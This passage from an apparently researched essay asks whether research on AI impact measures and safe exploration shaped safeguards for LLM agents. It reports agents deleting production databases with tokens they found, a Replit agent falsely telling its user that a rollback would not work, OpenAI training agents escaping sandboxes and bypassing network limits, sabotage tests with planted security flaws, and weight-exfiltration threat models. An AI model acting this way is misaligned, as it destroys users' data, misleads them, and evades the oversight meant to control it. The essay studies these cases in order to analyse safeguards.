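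The agent also sees very little of the world its actions affect. A gridworld agent gets the complete state at every step, but a coding agent gets only the text its tool calls return. It can list the folder without learning that a colleague's program reads one of the logs every night, or that a syncing service will delete the same files from three other computers. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, considers this the main difficulty. He writes that impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observing the state, and that few researchers have studied them when only part of the state is visible. He still calls studying these measures crucial and thinks it could help reduce existential risks.

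Osogami, who works at IBM Research, wanted a rule that regulators could apply without seeing the state. He proposed limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own, and raising the limit only when experience shows that slightly shorter sequences are very low-risk. He assumed that each single action is harmless under normal conditions, because developers can easily identify and exclude harmful ones. That assumption is doubtful for an agent with shell access, which can delete the dataset with one command.

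Most impact measures also need to know what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In a gridworld, the researcher runs the simulator again without the agent's move, but nobody has a simulator for a company's server. If an agent deletes the server's logs, perhaps a nightly clean-up job would have deleted them anyway, in which case the agent changed almost nothing. Or perhaps the disk would have filled up overnight and crashed the database, in which case nearly any deletion looks good by comparison. It isn't even clear what doing nothing means for a language-model agent, which could end its turn, ask a question or wait.

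The number of calculations is another obstacle. With the 30 auxiliary goals that Turner and colleagues used by default, an agent choosing among three commands needs 120 value estimates, 30 for each command and 30 for doing nothing. A task with 50 tool calls would need 6,000. In a gridworld, each estimate is a number in a table. A coding agent would have to predict how well it could pursue some other goal long into the future, and each prediction would require a specially trained model or another call to a language model. Anthropic's classifier, by comparison, runs once or twice per action.

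The need for extra computing power probably wouldn't have stopped developers on its own, though. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own models adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company is evidently willing to use more computing power for checks it trusts.

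Backups may have mattered more than any of these difficulties. If the program around the agent copies the folder before the deletion, every earlier state of the folder remains reachable and the reachability penalty falls to zero, so the developer does not need to calculate it. The copy protects the dataset and the logs equally well, without anyone having to decide which is valuable, and Git already makes such copies with little overhead. This explanation rests only on what developers built, since none of the documents explains why a company did without an impact measure. It also applies only to things a program can copy, such as files, and not to an e-mail that has already reached its recipient.

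### A penalty that adjusts itself

Two research systems from 2026 suggest that these obstacles aren't permanent. The one closer to the original theory is calibrated collective oversight, which William Overman and Mohsen Bayati introduced in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* in May. They kept the structure of attainable utility preservation but replaced its learned values with scores from any source, such as a small language model asked for its opinion. Each decision has five steps:

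1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a cautious default, such as leaving the decision to a person.
2. A group of overseers scores every proposed action.
3. For each action, the system adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from the scores they gave the default.
4. It subtracts that sum, multiplied by a penalty weight, from the action's usefulness and carries out the action with the highest result.
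5. It learns whether the action did harm, then raises or lowers the weight.

In symbols, the system chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$U(a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\big|$$

and then updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

$U(a)$ is the action's usefulness, $q_i(a)$ is overseer $i$'s score for it, and $a_0$ is the default. The loss $\ell_t$ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. The user chooses $\alpha$, the allowed share of harmful actions, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes.

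In the log-file task, suppose the agent rates the usefulness of deleting everything in the folder older than a month at 0.9, and that of the default, moving those files to the trash, at 0.5. Three overseers score the deletion 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and each scores the default 0.9. The differences add up to 1.2. At a weight of 0.2, the deletion's value after the penalty is $0.9-0.24=0.66$, which is above the default's 0.5, so the agent deletes the files and destroys the dataset. With a target of 5 percent and a step size of 0.3, the weight then rises by $0.3\times0.95$ to 0.485. The same deletion would now have a value of about 0.32, below the default's, and the agent would use the trash.

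Each harmless action lowers the weight by only 0.015, so it takes 19 of them to offset one harmful action. That is how the system holds the long-run rate near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the rate of harm after $n$ decisions is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is the weight at which the agent always chooses the default. If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and the weight starts at 0, the bound is 8.7 percent after 300 decisions and 5.4 percent after 3,000. The proof makes no assumption about which situations come up, so it holds even if an adversary picks them. It does require that the default never does harm, that at least one overseer's score separates every other action from the default, and that somebody reports each loss. Reports can be late or noisy, which weakens the bound but doesn't break it.

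Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. The low-effort patch was the default. The researchers then called a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten times to score each patch, giving it the issue, the patch and four randomly chosen files from the project.

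The last column of the table below is calculated from the first and last rows. It gives the share of issues that would be solved by choosing at random between the low-effort and high-effort patches, in the proportion that lets through the same share of flawed patches as in that row.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved | Solved by the random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
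| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The calibration kept the share of flawed patches close to or below each target. It also adapted when the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through another run. With a 5 percent target, the system's share of flawed patches after the jump was 6.1 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

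The overseers contributed much less. At every target, the system solved fewer than four more issues out of 300 than the random choice would have. The calibration is still useful, because making the random choice requires knowing in advance how often the high-effort patch is flawed, and using the system doesn't. But the weight can reach its target even with poor overseers, by falling back on the default more often. At the 5 percent target, the system accepted 15 flawed patches and solved seven more issues than always choosing low effort. Some of those solved issues may also have had flawed patches, because a patch only had to pass the project's tests to count as a solution.

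The overseers may have helped more in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games with labels for deception, theft and other wrongdoing. In one game, with a target of 10 percent, violations fell from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of the reward it would have earned without oversight. Choosing randomly between unrestricted and fully cautious play would have kept about 69 percent at the same violation rate, though rewards varied a lot between runs. The system's default was unusually good because the researchers defined it as the available action with the fewest labeled violations.

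Overman and Bayati also compared their method with attainable utility preservation, in a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's way rises and falls with the seasons. Both methods used the same learned values and differed only in whether the weight could change. At nearly the same rate of harmful steps, about 23 percent, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. In sample runs, the agent with the adjustable weight harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). It was less cautious in winter because each step was less likely to hurt an animal. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade, although the agent with the adjustable weight harmed slightly more animals across the two samples.

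This method gets around most of the obstacles in the log-file task. The overseers read text, so nobody has to list states, and they can judge from a partial view. A default action replaces the simulation of doing nothing, and a small model's rating replaces a learned value. However, the penalty no longer measures what the agent could still achieve. In the software test, it measured the difference between a reviewer's ratings of two patches. Because the formula counts differences in either direction, it also penalizes a patch that the reviewers rated higher than the default. Turner and colleagues penalized gains so that an agent wouldn't disable its own off switch. That reason hardly applies when the gain is a reviewer's approval of cleaner code.

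The method also raises the weight, and so becomes more careful, only after it detects harm. This is acceptable for patches, which a company can correct later, but a poor fit for the only copy of a dataset. Overman and Bayati say their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions.

### Reversibility from declared relations

*POLAR*, published in October 2026 by Kang, Cho and colleagues, is a check of that kind. It decides before each tool call whether the agent could undo the result, and it doesn't wait for any harm. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five relations. *POLAR* applies them to customer-service tools, but files make them easier to follow:

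| Relation | Example with files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | Move a file to the trash, then restore it | $w$ |
| The same tool reverses it under some condition | Rename a file, if nothing else has taken the old name | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool reverses it at a cost | Delete a downloaded file, then download it again | $w\times(1-\text{loss})$ |
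| It uses up something irreplaceable | Permanently delete the only copy | 0 |
| It affects the outside world | E-mail a file to a customer | 0 |

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the description. Before a call that would change something, the system reconstructs the current state from the database and the agent's earlier calls. It then works backward from the last proposed call, looking for a sequence of actions that would undo them all. The score of the sequence is the score of its weakest step:

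$$\phi=\min_u \phi(u)$$

The system refuses the call if no complete sequence exists or the score is below 0.80. Re-downloading a file, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, would score 0.855 and pass. A plan that moves ten logs to the trash and then e-mails a customer would score 0 because of the e-mail.

This check doesn't need a list of states or a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the tested version made no extra calls to a language model. But somebody has to write the relations for every tool. Leike and colleagues made the same objection to Weld and Etzioni's hand-written rules in 2017. Someone also has to choose the threshold, as with the penalty weight. In a diagnostic run on airline tasks, every decision examined had at least one proposed action that reached a threshold of 0.50, but only 36.6 percent had one that reached 0.80.

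Kang and colleagues tested the check in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models and up to 150 valid runs for each combination. The table shows how much the check changed the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemotron 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
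| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

The check improved the score in eight of the 18 cases. In the airline tasks, scores rose for weaker models but fell for the two strongest. In retail, scores fell for nearly every model. There the check mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because it classed them as affecting the outside world, though customers may well have wanted them. A general impact penalty has the same fault, since reversibility alone doesn't show whether the user asked for the change.

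Even the airline gains may not come from the reasoning about reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that treated a change as reversible only if another tool could exactly undo it. None of the airline tools had an exact inverse, so this version refused almost every change. It improved Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes may do better by making none. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations and that the task score doesn't measure prevented harm. Their system also never carries out the sequence it finds for undoing a change, so a refund that looks possible might fail when attempted.

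*POLAR* is unusual in naming both traditions that might have produced agent safeguards, software engineering and reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues say they build on the idea that reversibility is a matter of degree. They credit this idea to automated planning and to reinforcement learning, including the learned reset policy of Eysenbach and colleagues and the reversibility estimate of Grinsztajn and co-authors. They also discuss Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas and the agent systems that adapted them, but cite nothing by Krakovna or Turner. *POLAR* therefore documents an influence of safe-exploration research on a safeguard for language-model agents, but the safeguard is a research prototype, and its score is based on a person's description of the tools rather than learned.

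### Harm during training

Safe-exploration researchers were mainly concerned with what an agent does while it is still learning, and developers of language models now face that problem. On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was supposed to answer a search question using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the limits on its network access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

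OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. In July, its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI had strengthened the isolation of its training systems, restricted their network access and removed permissions they didn't constantly need. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these changes were not enough.

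OpenAI said that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", but an agent learning by trial may have to do something harmful at least once before a penalty has any effect. That was why Moldovan and Abbeel restricted which policies their simulated rover could try, instead of relying on it to learn from getting stuck.

Their method probably wouldn't have prevented this incident, though. It requires a model, even an uncertain one, of where each action leads. In its written argument for the safety of the run, OpenAI assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet. An exploration algorithm built on the same assumption would not have avoided the commands the agent used. A learned reset policy would have been no better, since the agent can't take back a question that an outside service has already received.

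Monitoring did work to an extent. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

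OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working toward that standard.

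The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, sorts the company's proposals into three groups:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding agents that cheat, clean up the training tasks, and penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track whether a model recognizes that it is in a test.
- **Containment.** They should strengthen sandboxes and the systems around them, have partly trained models search for gaps, and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.
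- **Monitoring.** They should watch for misaligned actions as they happen, alert a person who is on call, and pause the run automatically.

None of these proposals includes a safe-exploration algorithm, a guarantee that the agent can return to a safe state, a reset policy or an estimate of whether an action is reversible. The closest to an impact measure is the penalty for exploiting the test environment, but it penalizes cheating, while an impact measure would penalize lasting change whether or not the agent had cheated.

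In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company considers it responsible, for now, to train its frontier models without live internet access. The models work in sandboxes with restricted privileges, inside virtual machines on computers cut off from the internet, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. IT之家 adds that OpenAI can now stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The mechanism is built into the systems that run the models, so stopping a run no longer depends on how each research team set up its runs.

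These measures serve the same purpose as safe exploration. A stored copy of the web is a kind of simulator, where an agent can make mistakes with little harm to anyone outside. But the agent's learning algorithm doesn't have to predict which mistakes would be irreversible. OpenAI relies on the boundary to keep mistakes from affecting anyone outside, and on monitoring in case the boundary fails.

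## What do the engineering safeguards leave unsolved, and does the theory help?

OpenAI's escapes happened inside training systems that few outsiders can examine. Ordinary users of coding agents have lost data in simpler ways, and some of them, or the companies hosting their data, have publicly explained what failed and what they changed.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without approval. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had panicked at empty query results. Its answer is weak evidence about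 the cause, since language models readily produce plausible explanations for their own behavior.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the software didn't stop an agent doing development work from reaching the production database, which real users depend on. Undo was available, and Replit (2025) had announced checkpoint previews and a "time travel" feature two months earlier. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work in his case, and he found out only later that this was wrong. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a Replit spokesman saying that checkpoints reversed the loss.

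According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which he said would "prevent this categorically". He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The spokesman told IT Brew that the agent now searches Replit's documentation to give users accurate information about restoring data. In October, Replit (2025) added a seven-day period in which its support staff can recover a deleted database.

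*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes the second loss. In February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, which keeps a state file listing everything it controls. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of what already existed and began building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old state file over for comparison.

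The agent unpacked the old state file and replaced the current one with it. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run. But the state file now listed the production system of DataTalks.Club, his course platform, so the command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

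Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the swapped state file and approval from Grigorev, who had misunderstood the situation. A second confirmation prompt would probably not have helped, because he was already confident in his decision. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

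Afterwards, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, stored backups where Terraform couldn't delete them, and moved the state file to shared storage. A program now restores the database from its backup every night and runs a query to check that it works. The agent is no longer allowed to run Terraform commands.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a startup that used the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a request to delete a volume, the storage that held the database. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but its process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious.

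Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but a request sent directly to the company's servers deleted them at once. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS's founder complained that a single call had wiped the data and its backups without confirmation, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway has since recovered all the data. Both accounts may have been accurate when written. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that direct requests now have the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard.

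In each case the data was recovered because somebody had a copy that the agent had not destroyed. The fixes were to separate production from development, delay deletions, keep backups elsewhere and issue narrower tokens. Engineers knew all of these remedies before the accidents, but they had missed a route that these safeguards didn't cover. An agent that tries many ways of finishing a task is fairly likely to find such a route.

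### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how often agents do something they can't undo. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents running on Claude, then used Claude to classify them. It found that 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls in the sample, about 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way.

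Anthropic's staff could not inspect the data for privacy reasons, but they know that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. Some of the calls probably came from tests in which nothing real was at stake. About half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes recoverable. The proportion of irreversible calls could be much higher for agents that mostly handle correspondence or payments.

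A small share of calls can still be a substantial share of tasks. If every call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a task of 50 calls would be

$$1-0.992^{50}\approx 0.33$$

The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are concentrated in some agents, such as those that answer customers, while an agent that edits code may make none. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the loss, which at PocketOS came from a single call.

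Whether a call is irreversible also depends on systems that the agent may know nothing about. A request to delete a Railway volume could not be undone in April 2026, but in May the same request could be reversed within 48 hours. Anyone who classified the request from its text alone would have been wrong in one of those months.

### Labels for 536 tools

miclchen had complained that everyone recommends human approval for irreversible actions, but nobody had worked out which common actions those are. A useful list would have to record how long an action stays reversible, who might see its effects in the meantime, what else it sets off and how much reversing it costs. *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint of November 2026 by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, is an attempt at such a list. It covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol.

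| Class | What recovery requires | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since the tool changes nothing outside | 333 |
| Restorable | A full record of the earlier state, which the agent's user can write back before any outsider sees the change | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
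| Irreversible | Nothing will recover it | 115 |

More than a fifth of the tools are in the last class, compared with 0.8 percent of the calls in Anthropic's sample. The two figures are compatible because the first counts tools and the second counts calls. The definitions also differ. In the first, any tool meant to deliver content to outsiders counts as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

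Waghmare and Sufi converted the protocol's hints, such as read-only and destructive, into their own classes for the 481 tools with comparable hints. The converted hints differed from the preprint's classifications for 118 tools. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask permission. The hints were stricter for 41 and more lenient for 20, including 14 tools classified as irreversible in the preprint.

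The labels are uncertain, so the disagreements don't show that the hints are wrong. The researchers drafted the labels with AI assistance, and Sufi, the only reviewer, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, only 75 kept their original class, and nearly all the others moved to a more serious one. Labels at the reversible end were the least stable. The review covered all 31 "restorable" tools, and only one stayed in that class. Waghmare and Sufi disclose these limits and don't present the review as independent agreement.

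Part of the trouble is that a single registry label for an action such as "close tab" can't be right in every situation. In tests where an agent closed a browser tab with unsaved text, reopening the tab restored the text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In an editor with formatting, the text was lost in all three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi also checked when their guard would have asked for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these runs, 949 contained planted hostile instructions, and in 29 of those it was possible to identify which of the agent's actions carried out the attack. They compared the guard with a simple rule that asks before any action that changes data and allows all reads.

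| | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Guard, treating web pages as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The guard pauses 11 more attacks than the simple rule and makes nine more approval requests, but all 11 depend on how it treats fetching a web page. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats a request to an unapproved web address as a possible leak, because the address can carry stolen information, as it did in the `ping` attack. Without this check, the guard pauses the same number of attacks as the simple rule and makes four fewer approval requests. So the extra protection came from controlling where data can go, which is a familiar idea in security, and the reversibility labels added almost nothing in this test. The comparison also counts paused attacks, some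 of which may still go ahead because people approve most of the requests they see.

### Restoring over somebody else's work

In the preprint, Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone undoes an agent's change after a colleague has continued working. In one experiment, an agent edited a paragraph in a file, and the colleague then edited a different paragraph. Copying back the saved file removed both edits on all four versions of the file they tried. A cautious program, which restores a file only if nobody has touched it since the agent's edit, did nothing and left the decision to a person. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but it also gave up when both edits were on the same line.

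In another experiment, an agent created a database table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the states before and after would have reported a perfect recovery. With Git, the documented way to undo the agent's commit is to remove the latest commit, but the colleague had committed since, so the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

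Impact researchers had already met this problem when they used the starting state as the baseline in the sushi gridworld. *Can You Undo It?* cites relative reachability as background but doesn't connect it to its own results. The connection is an inference from comparing the two, and the file experiment is simple enough to check it with numbers. If we assume the colleague would have made the same edit whether or not the agent had acted, we can count how many of the two paragraphs differ from each baseline.

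| Response to the agent's mistake | Distance from the starting state | Distance from what would have happened without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the file alone | 2 | 1 |
| Copy back the saved file | 0 | 1 |
| Three-way merge | 1 | 0 |

The response that destroys the colleague's work scores best against the starting-state baseline, while the merge, which the colleague would also choose, scores best against the do-nothing baseline. The same reasoning explains why Brown and Patterson replayed two days of other people's requests after rewinding a mail server. Their replay approximated the do-nothing baseline, using a record of real requests instead of a simulator.

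However, the do-nothing baseline gives the wrong answer for the database table. Without the agent, the database would contain neither the table nor the row the colleague added to it. Deleting the table therefore leaves the database at a distance of zero from both baselines. Researchers had also seen this problem when an agent put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt.

Their remedy, the stepwise baseline, would compare deleting the table now with leaving it alone, and the lost row would count against the deletion. Undoing an action can have side effects of its own. Waghmare and Sufi's safer procedure made the same comparison more simply, by checking for later changes before deleting anything, and it preserved the row.

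The stepwise baseline doesn't settle whether to undo the agent's mistake. Removing the agent's paragraph also changes the file compared with leaving it alone, so the penalty applies to the removal too. Someone still has to specify that they want this change. The parallel is also limited in that the sushi agent interfered because this raised its score, whereas a rollback program has no score to improve and a person usually starts it.

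### Questions that a measure of impact can't answer

Measuring how much an action changes against a baseline doesn't show whether anybody authorized it. The request that deleted PocketOS's database carried a valid token, so Railway's servers accepted it. The token's owner had the right to delete the volume but had never asked anyone to delete it. Relative reachability would give the deletion the same penalty whether or not he had asked for it. Neither *POLAR* nor Anthropic's classifier has solved this problem.

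It is harder to decide who can authorize an action when it affects several people. Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete a shared branch that a colleague is still using. The developer may have the necessary permission on the server, but the colleague has had no say. Impact measures were designed for one agent with one reward, and their penalty cannot express a rule about whose consent counts. Teams already have such rules, for instance that a branch's owner must approve its removal, but it is hard to get an agent to find and follow them.

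A measure of impact is also only as accurate as the agent's beliefs about its environment. Grigorev and his agent both thought they were deleting duplicates created an hour earlier. A penalty calculated from that belief would have been small, because losing a fresh duplicate removes almost no future options. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes what looks like a similar error. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a program that doesn't recognize it can delete files stored elsewhere. Abdelwahab makes the general point that a person can tell production from staging (a copy used for testing) even when Railway's software treats them alike, while an agent may not.

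Deletion protection works better here because a protected database rejects a delete command whatever the agent believes the database is. Similarly, a 48-hour delay gives a better-informed person time to notice the mistake. But an agent that understands the protection can sometimes switch it off, as Grigorev acknowledges about his own.

No safeguard discussed so far undoes disclosure. If an agent posts salary figures in a public channel and deletes the message a minute later, the channel returns to its earlier state, but some people now know the figures. A designer could in principle include what people know in the state of the world, so that an impact measure would count the loss of secrecy, but the agent can't see who has read the message. Engineers can do little after a disclosure, so they try to prevent it by restricting where data can go.

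The Replit agent also made a false statement about rollback, a problem that neither field usually counts as a side effect. The statement changed nothing in the database, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. People need accurate information to decide what to do after an accident, and they often ask the agent that caused it.

### Does the theory have practical value?

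The incidents are good evidence that the theory was unnecessary. Replit, Railway and Grigorev repaired their systems without it, and their repairs protect against careless people and faulty scripts as well as agents. Impact researchers did identify some real problems, but engineers had often found them first. Database designers have long known that one user's write can silently erase another's, a problem they call the lost update, and Brown and Patterson had a working answer to the baseline problem for e-mail in 2003. The formal methods also need states, forecasts and penalty weights that nobody can supply for a real server. Trying to supply them would take time away from setting up access tokens with narrower permissions, which alone would have saved PocketOS's database.

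If this argument is right, the theory's defenders can't cite the accidents as evidence that the theory was neglected. A developer who had read every paper on impact measures would still have had to notice that one old route into Railway's servers lacked a delay, and none of the papers is about that.

One can accept all this and still value the theory for describing the problem and its traps. Engineers who worry about lost updates are thinking of programs that overwrite each other's changes by accident, and they have had little reason to consider a program that scores better by overwriting. Companies now use rewards to train agents on long tasks in simulated offices and code repositories, and an agent trained this way may exploit any flaw in how its designers measure damage.

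Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to leave unrelated files alone. An obvious method is to use a starting-state baseline, comparing the disk at the end of each practice task with the disk at the beginning and subtracting points for every unexpected difference. This would seem to work when the agent practices alone, because nobody else changes anything and the two baselines coincide. In a shared folder, however, the agent might revert its colleagues' edits to leave everything as it found it. A developer who knew the sushi gridworld would see the problem before training began and could add a simulated colleague to the practice tasks.

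Using the theory this way takes little work, because it only requires checking a proposed reward against a few small cases: the sushi, the vase on the belt, the off switch, and the person carrying a heavy box. Nobody has to calculate reachability. But the benefit is hard to see. No company has described avoiding a mistake because its staff knew these examples, and a competent engineer might have thought of the simulated colleague anyway.

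There is also an argument that the theory will matter later, when agents act on things that a program can't copy to a backup and that a sandbox can't isolate because the agent needs access to them. Anthropic's data suggest that people already supervise harder work less closely. People were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. The longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted work stretches in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though they have since shortened somewhat.

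Some of the tool calls that Anthropic found involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. These may have been simulations, but an agent that controls real equipment would face the kind of problem that safe-exploration researchers wrote about, such as a rover getting stuck or a robot having to clean up after itself. A laboratory can't be restored from a checkpoint after a fire, so the agent would have to predict which actions it could recover from, and those predictions would be worth a lot of computing power.

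The argument is strongest for an agent that pursues aims of its own. miclchen says that everyday mistakes are useful illustrations, but that the work is motivated by the harder case of an agent that tries to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside computer, or to sabotage safety research. Restoring a backup would not remove the outside copy, and a check for lost or altered files would find no damage because the original weights are still in place. Attainable utility preservation, by contrast, penalizes an agent for gaining the ability to achieve more, and a copy beyond anyone's control would greatly increase that ability.

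A penalty on the reward works only if it shapes the agent's aims, and training has already failed to do that for an agent with hidden aims. For this case, miclchen relies instead on delaying actions for review, which gives a monitor another chance to catch something it missed. An impact score might still help the reviewer decide which of a thousand waiting actions to examine closely. People outside the agent would calculate the score from their own knowledge of the system, not the agent's.

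### How far back to look

Much of this disagreement is about how long to wait before judging a theory, and two American studies from the 1960s show how much the length of the wait can affect the judgment. Project Hindsight, run by the Department of Defense, examined about 20 weapon systems to find which research and development had made them better than the equipment they replaced. The investigators counted roughly 700 contributions, which they called events, and mostly went back no further than 1945, about 20 years. They classed 91 percent as technology and 9 percent as science. Research done without any practical need in mind made up only 0.3 percent, about two events.

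The National Science Foundation, which funds a lot of such research, commissioned its own study, TRACES, published in 1968. TRACES followed five innovations back about 50 years: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video recorder, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. It counted about 340 key events and classed 70 percent as research with no particular application in mind, 20 percent as research directed at a practical goal, and 10 percent as development. The undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, a period that Hindsight had mostly left out.

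The studies differed in what they counted as well as in the span they covered. Hindsight counted improvements in one generation of weapons over the previous one, so it left out knowledge that both generations shared. TRACES counted whatever had led to an innovation from its origins, which makes early science much easier to find. Each study's conclusion also suited the kind of spending its sponsor was responsible for.

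A Hindsight-style count for Claude Code or Codex would include Git, seccomp, bubblewrap and the Model Context Protocol, but no impact measure. Looking back 50 years or more would add Interlisp's undo, Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas, but still nothing from reinforcement learning, because its research on side effects is only about ten years old. If the side-effects work published between 2016 and 2020 followed the pattern in TRACES, it would have its main influence between about 2036 and 2050. AI products develop much faster than electron microscopes did, so the wait could be shorter, and a lack of use so far would then be stronger evidence that the theory doesn't help.

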